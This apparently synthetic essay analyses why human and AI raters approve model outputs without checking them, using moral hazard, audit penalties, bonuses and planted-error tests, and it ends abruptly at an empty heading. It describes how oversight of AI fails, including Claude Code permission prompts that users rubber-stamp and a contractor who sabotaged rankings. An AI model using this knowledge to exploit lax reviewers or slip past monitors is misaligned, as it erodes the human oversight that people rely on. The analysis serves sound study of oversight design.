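# Incentives of human and AI raters who approve model outputs without checking them

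## Why a rater might approve without checking

Companies that build AI models use raters, who may be people or other AI systems, to approve or reject the models' outputs. An output might be an answer to a medical question, a change to a program or a command proposed by an AI agent. Checking each one properly takes time, but most are good, so a rater who approves all of them unread is usually right, and the company paying for the work may not notice. Economists know the general problem from insurance and employment contracts. It is unusually severe in rating because a careful approval looks the same as a careless one.

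### Who rates, and what the votes are for

Paid annotators supply much of the judgement used in training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs of a model. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people have ranked the same output. Third, a second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the original model towards high scores. A careless ranking can therefore do more damage than one misjudged answer, because the reward model applies what it learned to outputs that no annotator sees.

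Rating model outputs can be demanding. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the contractor summarises the user's request in a sentence, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the expected behaviour, scores each answer from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour. A score from 1 to 7 gives more information than a yes or no, but raters still have a reason to skip the reading, because entering a 5 and a plausible sentence takes much less time than reading four answers.

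Ratings are also used to measure models. Google told reporters in December 2024 that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company see how well its systems work, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers to grade outputs in their own fields.

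Other raters decide what an AI system may do next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. If the user wrongly approves the command, it takes effect at once, perhaps on a production database. The rater can also be a classifier, a model trained to sort commands into safe and risky. In August 2026, Anthropic began making classifier approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier's checks use computation rather than a person's time.

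### Moral hazard, free-riding and unchecked approval

Moral hazard arises when someone is paid for effort that the payer cannot observe. A salaried night watchman, for example, may sleep on the job. Similarly, whoever pays a rater receives a vote but cannot see whether the rater read the output.

An approval is unchecked if the rater did not do the work needed to find out whether the output is good, and wrong if the output is bad. Most unchecked approvals are correct because most outputs are good, and raters who do everything asked of them still approve some bad outputs.

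A rater can free-ride only on a panel, where the organisation combines several raters' votes on the same output into one decision. Free-riding means saving one's own effort because other members may do the work. The idea goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises his argument, each member's share of the common benefit shrinks as a group grows, but the effort of contributing does not, so a rational member leaves the contributing to others. Hila extends this to people who rely on AI output without verifying it. Each of them saves time, but together they weaken the standards of knowledge they all depend on, which gives the situation the form of a prisoner's dilemma. However, Hila also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people often cooperate where Olson would expect them to defect, if they deal with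 each other repeatedly and can talk.

A lone rater cannot free-ride, as there is nobody to leave the work to, but moral hazard applies to that rater in full.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. An organisation shows raters outputs, 5% of which are bad (the error rate, *p*). A proper check takes ten minutes, so at $30 an hour it costs $5 (the checking cost, *c*). A rater who checks a bad output finds the fault with probability 0.8 (the catch rate, *d*). Each wrong approval does $1,000 of harm. Raters who check never reject a good output.

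A check has value only when the output is bad and the rater finds the fault. Its expected value to the organisation is therefore

*p* × *d* × harm = 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40,

against a cost of $5. The organisation should want every output checked.

Suppose a rater earns a fixed fee per output, whether or not their vote is right. A rater who skips the check collects the same fee and saves ten minutes, worth $5, while the $40 belongs to somebody else. Under hourly pay, skipping the check saves effort more than money, unless the rater can bill for other work in that time, but the rater still has a reason to skip it. Any rater who notices that the extra work doesn't change their pay has this incentive, including one who is neither lazy nor dishonest.

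Over 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, a rater who never checks compares with one who always does as follows.

| | Never checks | Always checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong approvals | 50 | 10 |
| Harm | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Time spent checking, at $30 an hour | $0 | $5,000 |
| Share of outputs approved | 100% | 96% |
| Share of votes that are right | 95% | 99% |

The last row is a problem because the two raters' accuracy differs by only four percentage points, although one has let through five times as much harm as the other. In general, the rater who never checks is right with probability 1 − *p* and the rater who always checks is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), so the gap between them is *p* × *d*, which shrinks as the model under review improves. At an error rate of 1%, the two score 99% and 99.8%, although a check is still worth $8 and costs $5.

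Small samples make it even harder to tell a rater who checks from one who doesn't. If the organisation establishes the truth about 20 randomly chosen outputs, a rater who never checks has a 36% chance of a spotless record, because the sample may contain no bad outputs. The share of bad outputs caught separates the two raters much better, at 80% for the one who checks and 0% for the one who doesn't, but bad outputs are scarce by assumption, so a small sample contains few with which to measure it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar example for automated graders, in which a sample of 100 items drawn in natural proportions may contain only two defects, so that missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

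By the same arithmetic, a check is worthwhile for the organisation only when *p* × *d* × harm exceeds *c*, which with these figures means an error rate above 0.625%. Below that rate, approving outputs unread is the sensible policy for everyone involved.

Some organisations openly choose to leave some output unchecked. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI tools on six kinds of financial document work and asked how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When a tool did not state its confidence in its answers, the reviewer had no basis for skipping any and had to review 100% of them. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, although three of the 20 configurations tested this way then exceeded the error limit. About half the output then goes unchecked, but the organisation has chosen this and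 can price the risk. Moral hazard arises when the organisation pays for checks that reviewers do not carry out.

### Not checking and failing to find

A bad output with an approval next to it does not reveal what went wrong, and several quite different failures leave the same record.

The rater may have looked and missed the fault. In the example, even a perfectly diligent rater misses one bad output in five, and in practice the catch rate can be far lower. Engadget, relaying a TechCrunch report, described guidance telling contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google reasonably replied that such raters could still give useful feedback on matters like formatting. But a rater without medical training can spend the full ten minutes on a wrong dosage and find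 nothing. Jarmak points out that a reviewer may also appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. In both cases, paying raters more to try harder would waste money.

A rater may also approve without checking because the client allows too little time. A freelance communications expert told bianet that the client on her project, a leading AI laboratory, sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues received no pay for assignments that ran over. If the client in the example allows five minutes for an output that takes ten to check, a rater who checks it properly loses the fee. Approvals given within that limit are unchecked by the definition above, since nobody did the necessary work, but the client chose the limit and can change it.

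A rater with no conflict of interest may still skip checks because they trust the model too much. Suppose the rater owns the business and would bear the whole $1,000, but believes that the model errs once in 200 outputs when it really errs once in 20. The rater would then value a check at 0.005 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $4, which is $1 less than it costs, so skipping it would seem prudent. In Hila's model, users keep their habits while enough outputs seem satisfactory and change them when errors become noticeable. This suggests how the mistaken belief can last, since a rater who has stopped checking will notice few errors. Telling the rater the true error rate would address the problem, but changing their pay might not.

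Finally, raters may collude by agreeing with each other, or with the people whose model is under review, to approve outputs regardless of quality. Collusion is hard to infer from votes. Jarmak notes that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. These graders may never have spoken to each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, does not help because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, which makes the statistic undefined.

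### Raters with no right answer to find

Whether an output is good or bad often depends on the rater's opinion, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public whose choice settles the matter.

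Whether anyone can check a rater's work depends on the rater's role. Gold labels, which are answers written by the designers, are a natural test for raters who stand in for the designers. Agreement between raters is also informative for that role, and for questions of fact, where careful people should agree. Neither test suits raters who report their own tastes or speak for a divided public, because their disagreement may be what the developer needs to learn about. For these raters, *p* and *d* have no clear meaning.

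Raters can still shirk on matters of taste. If someone prefers one of two poems without reading either, their vote carries no information, but nobody can show that it is wrong. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one. This also helps here, because a developer can score a rater's judgement of whether an answer is factually correct without scoring their judgement of whether it is pleasant to read.

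### Documented cases

The best evidence that people approve without checking comes from figures on Claude Code that Anthropic published in August 2026. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fully diligent rater in the example approves 96%. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of individual permission requests, which it attributes to a difference in scrutiny. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they want something else, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

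Anthropic's experiment provides much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that the danger was detectable.

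The other testers may not have checked, or they may have checked without recognising the danger. The share of faults caught is the share of outputs checked multiplied by the catch rate, so we cannot tell from that share alone which happened. With the example's catch rate of 0.8, a result of 13.6% would mean that about one tester in six was checking. The result would equally fit if all the testers checked but mostly did not recognise a dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which favours the first explanation. They could hardly have forgotten what they knew about commands in one sitting, whereas attention does fade, although a tired person may also check honestly but badly.

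There is reason to discount the result somewhat, since Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not touch their own files, and people with something to lose may check more carefully. But many real users have openly stopped checking. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which act directly on the computer. Moral hazard is the wrong name for this when developers work on private machines, because they bear the risk themselves, but it fits employees with access to company systems, who put their employer at risk.

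The evidence about annotators is thinner and relies more on personal accounts. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which covers the same investigation, adds that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors and that reviewers look for signs such as unusually fast turnaround. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, said it removes anyone it confirms has done this. Handing the work to an AI system may or may not leave an output unchecked, depending on what the system does with it.

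Another contractor, who had trained models for multiple firms, was more direct, claiming to "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly", or else to pick the worst output on purpose. Choosing at random avoids the work of reading, but reliably finding the worst output takes as much reading as finding the best, so picking it on purpose looks more like sabotage than shirking. This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how common either habit is. The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, which is close to the reasoning Olson expected from a member of a very large group.

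## Setting the penalty for a wrong approval

A rater on a fixed fee loses nothing by skipping a check, so an organisation might penalise each wrong approval it discovers with a fine, withheld pay or the loss of the job. Most outputs are good and most votes are never reviewed, so a skipped check rarely leads to a penalty. If a check takes ten minutes, the penalty must therefore be far larger than ten minutes' pay to make checking worthwhile for the rater.

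### The smallest penalty that works

Suppose the organisation later establishes the truth about one output in ten (the audit rate, *a*) and charges the rater a penalty, *F*, if the output was bad and the rater approved it. A rater who approves everything unread can expect to lose *p* × *a* × *F* on each output. A rater who checks spends *c* every time, and still pays the penalty when the check misses a fault that an audit then exposes, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *a* × *F*. Checking costs the rater no more than not checking when

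*p* × *d* × *a* × *F* ≥ *c*, or *F* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *d* × *a*).

In the example, this gives $5 / (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1) = $1,250. The penalty is 250 times the cost of a check because a check spares the rater a penalty only once in 250 outputs.

The penalty required to make a rater check is proportional to the cost of checking and inversely proportional to the error rate. If the model improves until only 0.5% of its outputs are bad, the required penalty rises to $12,500. At that error rate, checking isn't worth the cost if a wrong approval does $1,000 of harm. If it does $10,000 of harm, a check is worth $40, and raters would need to face the $12,500 penalty to do it.

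The audit rate *a* should be the chance that a wrong approval is discovered, by an audit or otherwise. People will notice if a command wipes a database, so *a* is close to 1 without any auditing, and a penalty of $125 would be enough. But a bad ranking used to train a reward model may never be discovered, in which case no penalty would be enough.

Raters act on the error rate they believe, so a rater who puts it at 0.5% will ignore a penalty of $1,250. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects done with an AI system. Workers who overrate the system cut their effort so much that, over some range, a more capable system lowers total performance. One remedy in Qi and Wang's model is to charge workers part of the AI's running cost, which leads them to put more effort into each project. Another is to correct their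 beliefs, which for a rater who overrates the AI is surely cheaper than a tenfold penalty. Correction can backfire with raters who think the AI is worse than it is, because they have less reason to check once they learn its true error rate. Qi and Wang similarly find that correcting workers who underrate the AI does not always raise profit.

A lower catch rate also raises the penalty needed. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) fitted a model of AI-assisted work to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. They inferred from these figures and the model's assumptions that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. A rater with that catch rate would need a penalty of about $10,750 in the example, and would mostly pay it for faults they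 had looked for and missed. The estimate comes from a single clinician, who was counted as right only when all 14 findings in a case matched the experts', and Huang and colleagues offer it as an illustration rather than a test.

Below the threshold, a purely self-interested rater checks nothing, so a penalty of $1,200 achieves no more than a penalty of zero. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their model, where a small difference in the ability to verify can move a worker between doing a task by hand, delegating it to AI, and delegating it and verifying the result. Real raters differ in speed and conscience, so an organisation that raises its penalty gradually would probably see some start checking before others.

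An organisation that does not know the error rate can set the penalty at the harm divided by the audit rate, which is $10,000 here. The rater then has a reason to check exactly when a check is worth its cost to the organisation, whatever the value of *p*. However, a diligent rater would expect to pay $10 per output in penalties for errors missed despite checking, and the fee would have to cover that.

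### Rejecting everything

If the organisation penalises only wrong approvals, a rater can avoid the penalty by rejecting every output unread. At *F* = $1,250, always approving and always checking each cost the rater $6.25 per output. For checking, that is $5 of time and $1.25 in expected penalties. Rejecting everything must cost at least as much, so the organisation also needs to charge the rater *G* for each false rejection that an audit finds. A rater who rejects everything pays an average of (1 − *p*) × *a* × *G* per output, or 0.095 × *G*, which reaches $6.25 when *G* is about $66.

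This charge is small because good outputs are common, and it hardly changes as the model improves. At an error rate of 0.5% it is about $63, even though the penalty for a wrong approval has risen tenfold. But if the organisation doubles *F* to $2,500 to leave a margin for error, honest misses become more expensive. A diligent rater's cost then rises to $7.50 an output, and *G* must rise to about $79.

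The organisation can penalise wrong rejections only if it audits rejected outputs. A wrong approval may be discovered through the harm it does, but when someone rejects a good output, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. An organisation that relies on accidents and complaints to find mistakes will therefore find mostly wrong approvals, and its raters will learn that rejecting is safe.

Blanket rejection is easy to notice, because a diligent rater in the example rejects only 4% of outputs. A rater who glances at each output and rejects whatever looks doubtful is harder to spot. With charges of $1,250 for a wrong approval and $66 for a wrong rejection, rejecting has the lower expected charge whenever the rater puts the chance of a fault above 5%. The rater may put it that high for a long or unfamiliar answer before reading it properly. The organisation would then lose many good outputs and get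 few real checks.

### Rare audits and very large penalties

Audits are expensive because somebody has to establish the truth. The condition for checking depends only on the product of *a* and *F*, so an organisation could audit a tenth as often and make the penalty ten times as large. The economist Gary Becker made the classic form of this argument about crime in 1968. Catching offenders takes police time, but raising a fine costs society little, so a high fine with a low chance of detection can deter crime just as well for less money.

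Suppose an audit costs $20 and a full-time rater handles 12,000 outputs a year. The organisation could choose any of these arrangements, which all give the rater the same incentive on average.

| Audit rate | Audit cost per output | Penalty | Penalties a diligent rater expects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | $1,250 | 12 |
| 1% | $0.20 | $12,500 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | $0.02 | $125,000 | 0.12 |

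The last arrangement is by far the cheapest in theory, but a rater on $30 an hour earns $60,000 a year, and few could pay a penalty of more than twice that. If the most a rater can lose is $500 in withheld pay, any larger penalty has the same effect as a $500 one, and the organisation would have to audit at least 25% of outputs. Once the error rate falls below 1.25%, even auditing every output would not give this rater a reason to check. Legal scholars call people who cannot pay what they owe judgment-proof. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, credits Shavell and Summers with showing in the 1980s that the effective limit on such a person's liability is the money that can be collected from them, rather than the court's award.

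Penalties can also lead raters to quit. In the example, a diligent rater loses $15,000 a year to penalties under each arrangement, or $1.25 an output, and so needs a fee of $6.25 an output to be as well off as in other work at $30 an hour. If the fee stays at $5, diligent raters have a reason to quit. A rater facing a large penalty may also quit before paying it.

A higher fee makes up for the average loss, but most people also dislike risk. Under the first arrangement, a diligent rater pays about a dozen penalties a year and can budget for them. Under the last, about one diligent rater in nine loses $125,000 each year and the others lose nothing. Many people who would accept the first for an extra $15,000 would refuse the last or ask for far more. The organisation saves nearly $24,000 a year per rater on audits, but may have to spend much of that on higher fees.

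All three arrangements punish raters for honest misses, so a rater who checks everything still pays a fifth as many penalties as one who checks nothing. The organisation could excuse raters who can prove that they checked. The careful rater would then pay no penalties, and the smallest effective *F* would fall from $1,250 to $1,000. However, many organisations lack reliable evidence of checking.

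Courts may refuse to enforce a large penalty even when the rater could pay it. Bauer models a related problem for firms that sell AI-assisted expert work and promise the client a fixed sum if the work fails. To compensate the client fully on average, the sum must be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure, for the same reason that the organisation above divided the harm by the audit rate. But the sum cannot exceed the capital available to the firm or the multiple of the loss that a court will enforce.

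Since 2015, English courts have treated such a clause as a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that courts might accept effective human oversight as such an interest. In the model, they do so only where contracts can distinguish firms with real oversight from firms without it, which requires courts to enforce more than compensation. Expectations can therefore settle on plain compensation, which is always possible, or on a more generous standard, which survives in Bauer's calibration for England if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, expectations can fall below that level and stay there after the cover returns. For the United States and Austria, only compensation is possible in the model. If the rater's penalty could not exceed the $1,000 of harm,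 the organisation in the example would have to audit 12.5% of outputs rather than 10%.

Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and publishes a practitioners' book that draws on this work, and so could profit if firms find liability for AI oversight complicated. The paper discloses both interests, its replication code is public, and software has verified part of the proof, but the premises could still be wrong. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted oversight as a legitimate interest, and the figure of 1.77 comes from calibration, not from measured outcomes. The limit set by a defendant's assets rests on older, independent work, so it deserves more confidence than the predicted collapse of the legal standard. The model also concerns firms and their clients, and employment law may well make it harder for an employer to collect such sums from an individual rater.

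### Dismissal instead of a fine

An organisation that cannot fine raters can stop giving them work. A dismissed rater loses the difference between this job and the next best one, which is nothing if an equally good job is waiting. So the organisation must pay more than the going rate for the threat to work. Economists call higher pay meant to discourage shirking an efficiency wage.

Suppose it pays $6.25 an output, which is $1.25 more than the rater's time is worth, and dismisses anyone at their first exposed wrong approval. A diligent rater misses a fault and has it exposed about once in 1,000 outputs, so the job lasts 1,000 outputs on average and keeping it is worth 1,000 × $1.25 = $1,250, which equals the required penalty. If the model's error rate falls to 0.5%, the job lasts 10,000 outputs on average and keeping it is worth $12,500, which again equals the required penalty. Dismissal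 can therefore remain a large enough penalty as the model improves, without any increase in the fee.

The threat of dismissal only works if the rater expects enough future work, though. Ten thousand outputs take about ten months of full-time work, and many rating projects are shorter. With 1,000 outputs left and an error rate of 0.5%, the organisation would have to pay about $13 an output above the going rate, and the threat would still weaken as the project went on, until the last output, when the rater would have no future work to lose. Dismissal is also a harsh response to an honest miss, since at the original error rate a rater who checks everything would lose the job after about four weeks on average.

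### Bonuses and the contracting paradox

If the rater has nothing to forfeit, the organisation can pay a bonus for each correct vote. If it audits every vote, the bonus must be *c* / (*p* × *d*) = $125 to make checking worthwhile for the rater. But a rater who checks is right 99% of the time, so the organisation pays about $124 an output for a check worth $40. Auditing fewer votes does not reduce this amount, because the bonus for each audited vote must rise in proportion.

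Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this kind of problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, people review more outputs that turn out to be fine, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-generated summary for managers from Knowledge at Wharton, reports their finding that this can lead sensible organisations away from human–AI collaboration even where it would produce the best outcomes. An organisation may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. It may also prefer a less reliable system because people stay more engaged with it.

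The example can produce a seemingly perverse preference for the less reliable system. Suppose each wrong approval does $10,000 of harm, and the organisation can either pay the accuracy bonus or leave outputs unchecked. Its costs per output, excluding audits, are as follows.

| Error rate | Expected bonus | Harm that checks miss | Total with checking | Total without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
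| 5% | $124 | $100 | $224 | $500 |
| 3% | $207 | $60 | $267 | $300 |
| 2% | $311 | $40 | $351 | $200 |
| 0.5% | $1,249 | $10 | $1,259 | $50 |

Replacing the model that errs 5% of the time with one that errs 3% of the time raises the organisation's cost from $224 to $267, because the larger bonus outweighs the reduction in harm. At 2%, the organisation gives up on checking and bears $200 of harm, although its total cost would be $45 if it could buy checks at their real cost of $5. The organisation therefore prefers the 5% model only to models with error rates between about 2.2% and 5%. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a related model in which a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse results because the people using it put in less effort.

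Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They prove that if pay depends linearly on accuracy and the rater is indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's finding as a special case. Under more elaborate rules, such as a prize for overall accuracy, the minimum they prove grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but still has no upper limit.

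The paradox depends heavily on the assumption in their model that the organisation can never take money from the rater. At an error rate of 0.5% and an audit rate of 10%, a penalty of $12,500 falls on a diligent rater once in 10,000 outputs, so the rater's total expected cost stays at $6.25 an output. If the organisation used bonuses instead, it would have to pay $12,500 on nearly every audited vote. In this form, the paradox arises because the rater has no money to lose, as well as from the AI model's reliability. It also depends on rewarding all correct votes equally, and planting errors among the outputs avoids it.

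Giving raters only the outputs that are likely to be bad would also reduce the cost of the incentive. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment reduced their effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy they identify lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people. Bastani and Cachon similarly favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

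Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and each bad one still causes $1,000 of harm if approved. The model has high confidence in 800 of them, of which four are bad, and low confidence in the other 200, of which 46 are bad. The organisation can sensibly leave the 800 unread, since only 0.5% of them are bad. Raters then receive only the other 200, of which 23% are bad, so the smallest penalty that makes them check falls from $1,250 to about $272. This works only if the model's confidence predicts its errors well, because nobody will catch the errors in the unread outputs.

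### Making the check cheaper

The organisation can also reduce *c*. Halving the cost of a check without making it less thorough halves both the penalty and the accuracy bonus.

Better models will not necessarily do this by themselves. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) divides a reviewer's work on an output into deciding what kind of claim it makes, judging the claim, and acting on the judgement. Naito argues that deciding the kind of claim does not get easier as models improve, because general-purpose models can produce any kind, and that acting on the judgement depends on human labour. The work of judging may shrink, but largely because reviewers skip checks when errors are rare. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, *c* stays roughly level while *p* falls, and the penalty keeps rising.

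A rater may also avoid finding faults because finding one creates more work. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who detects an AI error must redo the task, which reduces the gain from verifying. If a rater in the example had to spend 40 unpaid minutes, worth $20, writing up each rejection, the smallest effective penalty would rise from $1,250 to $1,450. Paying for the write-up separately would remove this increase.

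Giving raters less time per output does not lower the cost of a proper check. Naito cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. In the example, a five-minute check that finds 40% of faults needs the same $1,250 penalty as a ten-minute check that finds 80%, because both the cost and the catch rate are halved. However, the five-minute check lets through three times as many bad outputs.

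A better interface might save time without this loss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and keeps a record of its steps. In the first study, participants used the existing record, which they found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another case, a participant believed the record when it showed that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

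The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

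In the example's terms, the new interface seems to have lowered *c* and left *d* roughly unchanged, which would allow a smaller penalty. The added confidence could partly offset this by leading raters to check less. With only 12 participants, the third study could easily have missed a real change in accuracy. It also asked participants to look for errors, so it doesn't show whether an easier check would persuade raters who currently skip it.

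### Paying for the check itself

If the organisation can see whether a rater checked, it can pay for the check directly. Huang and colleagues add such a reward to their model by tying a worker's pay to observable verification effort. In their calculations, more workers then verify what they delegate, and AI makes a worker less valuable to the institution in a narrower range of cases, though the effect depends on the worker's ability. In the example, the organisation would pay $5 for each check, no matter how rare errors became or how few votes it audited.

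However, the organisation usually sees only traces of a check, such as the time a rater spent on the page or a written justification, and a rater can fake these. Suppose the organisation pays only when it sees these traces, and faking them takes $4 worth of the rater's time. A real check then costs the rater only $1 more than a fake one, and a penalty of $250 is enough to make the real check worthwhile. If faking takes only 50 cents' worth of time, the penalty must be $1,125, and the organisation gains very little by asking for traces.

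The most useful evidence is therefore hard to produce without checking the output. For a financial summary, it might be the page and line of the source document that supports each figure. For a change to a program, it might be the result of a test that the rater wrote. Either would take a diligent rater little extra time and would give the organisation grounds to excuse a rater who checked but missed an error.

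## Auditing with planted errors, and paying for catches

An organisation can use its records to find some evidence of whether its raters check outputs. It can get much better evidence by mixing planted errors, outputs it knows to be bad, into the ordinary work. It can also pay raters a bonus for each planted error they catch, and the bonus does not have to rise as the model improves.

### Signs in the records

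The simplest sign that a rater isn't checking is the time spent on each output. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a rater regularly approves after 40 seconds, the rater is not checking properly. The interface can also record which evidence a rater opens. Somebody who approves a financial summary without opening the accounts behind it cannot have compared the two. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), which covers small tasks that companies give to many online workers, describes behavioural traits that correlate with performance as one way to estimate a worker's quality. Records like these are better evidence that a rater is careless than that a rater is careful, because they are easy to fake.

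Approval rates should also fall as outputs get harder. Suppose the model errs on 1% of easy outputs and 15% of hard ones. A rater who checks everything and catches 80% of faults approves 99.2% of the easy outputs and 88% of the hard ones, while a rater who checks nothing approves everything. The rater who checks has only a 2% chance of approving 30 hard outputs in a row, compared with 29% for the ordinary mix, where 5% are bad, so approving 30 in a row is much stronger evidence of not checking when the outputs are hard. The organisation can sort outputs by difficulty without knowing which are faulty, for instance by how often the model has erred on similar requests. But a rater who learns of the comparison can defeat it by rejecting about one hard output in eight at random, which gives the expected approval rates but catches only about an eighth of the faults.

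### Testing raters with planted errors

Crowdsourcing platforms have long hidden gold questions, whose answers the organisation already knows, among ordinary tasks. A rater who approves everything scores well on gold questions drawn at random from a good model's outputs, but misses every planted error.

A test with more planted errors can distinguish more finely between raters. The table compares two tests at the example's catch rate of 0.8. One fails raters who catch fewer than two of five planted errors, and the other fails those who catch fewer than 12 of 20.

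| Share of outputs the rater checks | Chance of failing with 5 planted errors | Chance of failing with 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 80% | 6% | 27% |
| 50% | 34% | 94% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

An audit with five planted errors is enough to identify a rater who never checks, but two-thirds of raters who check half the time will pass it. With twenty planted errors, nearly all of the raters who check half the time fail, while most of those who skip one check in five still pass.

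If 5% of the outputs a rater reviews are planted errors, the rater will see 20 of them in 400 outputs, or a little over eight working days. If the organisation instead audited a random 10% of the rater's work, and 5% of outputs were bad, it would need about 4,000 outputs and 400 audits to find 20 bad ones. This would take four months and cost $8,000 at $20 an audit. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would need 40,000 outputs, which is more than three years of one rater's work.

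The right pass mark depends on how many planted errors a diligent rater would catch. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), two AI judges received all the evidence they needed to find 553 planted faults in records of research results. One found 342 and the other 319, while a conventional program found all 553. A rater who checked everything but caught only 62% of the errors, the better judge's rate, would fail the 12-out-of-20 test about a third of the time. An organisation should therefore try its planted errors on people it has watched doing the checks before it fails anyone for missing them.

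### Why pay for accuracy has to keep rising

Planted errors are also the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose for the rising cost of accuracy bonuses. In their model, a worker receives an AI system's answer to each task, which is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *c*(*e*), and corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*). Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and finds no more errors. A worker who makes no effort submits the AI's answers unchanged. The accuracy of the submitted work is

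1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)),

which is the accuracy of the example's diligent rater, with *q*(*e*) in place of *d*.

The employer learns only which answers are right. It can use any payment rule based on that information, as long as the worker never owes money. Such rules include paying for each correct answer, checking a random sample, and awarding a prize for a high overall score. They also include gold questions if the AI is as accurate on them as on the other questions.

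Now suppose the worker tries slightly harder. This matters only when the AI is wrong, so accuracy rises by *p* × *q*′(*e*) for each unit of effort, where *q*′ is the slope of *q*. If expected pay rises by *s* for each unit of accuracy, the worker gains *s* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), which must cover the extra cost *c*′(*e*). The employer therefore needs

*s* ≥ *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*)).

Under linear pay, *s* is the same at every level of accuracy. Because pay cannot fall below zero, a worker with nearly perfect accuracy must receive nearly *s* or more. Expected pay is therefore at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on the effort the employer wants.

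The employer could try to save money by making pay rise steeply only near perfect accuracy. At an accuracy of *x*, the slope must be at least *C*/(1 − *x*). Adding up these slopes from an accuracy of 0 to 1 − *p* gives a minimum pay of *C* × log(1/*p*), measured by how much the worker values the money. When *p* falls from 5% to 0.5%, this minimum rises by 77%, compared with a tenfold rise under linear pay.

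### A bonus for each catch

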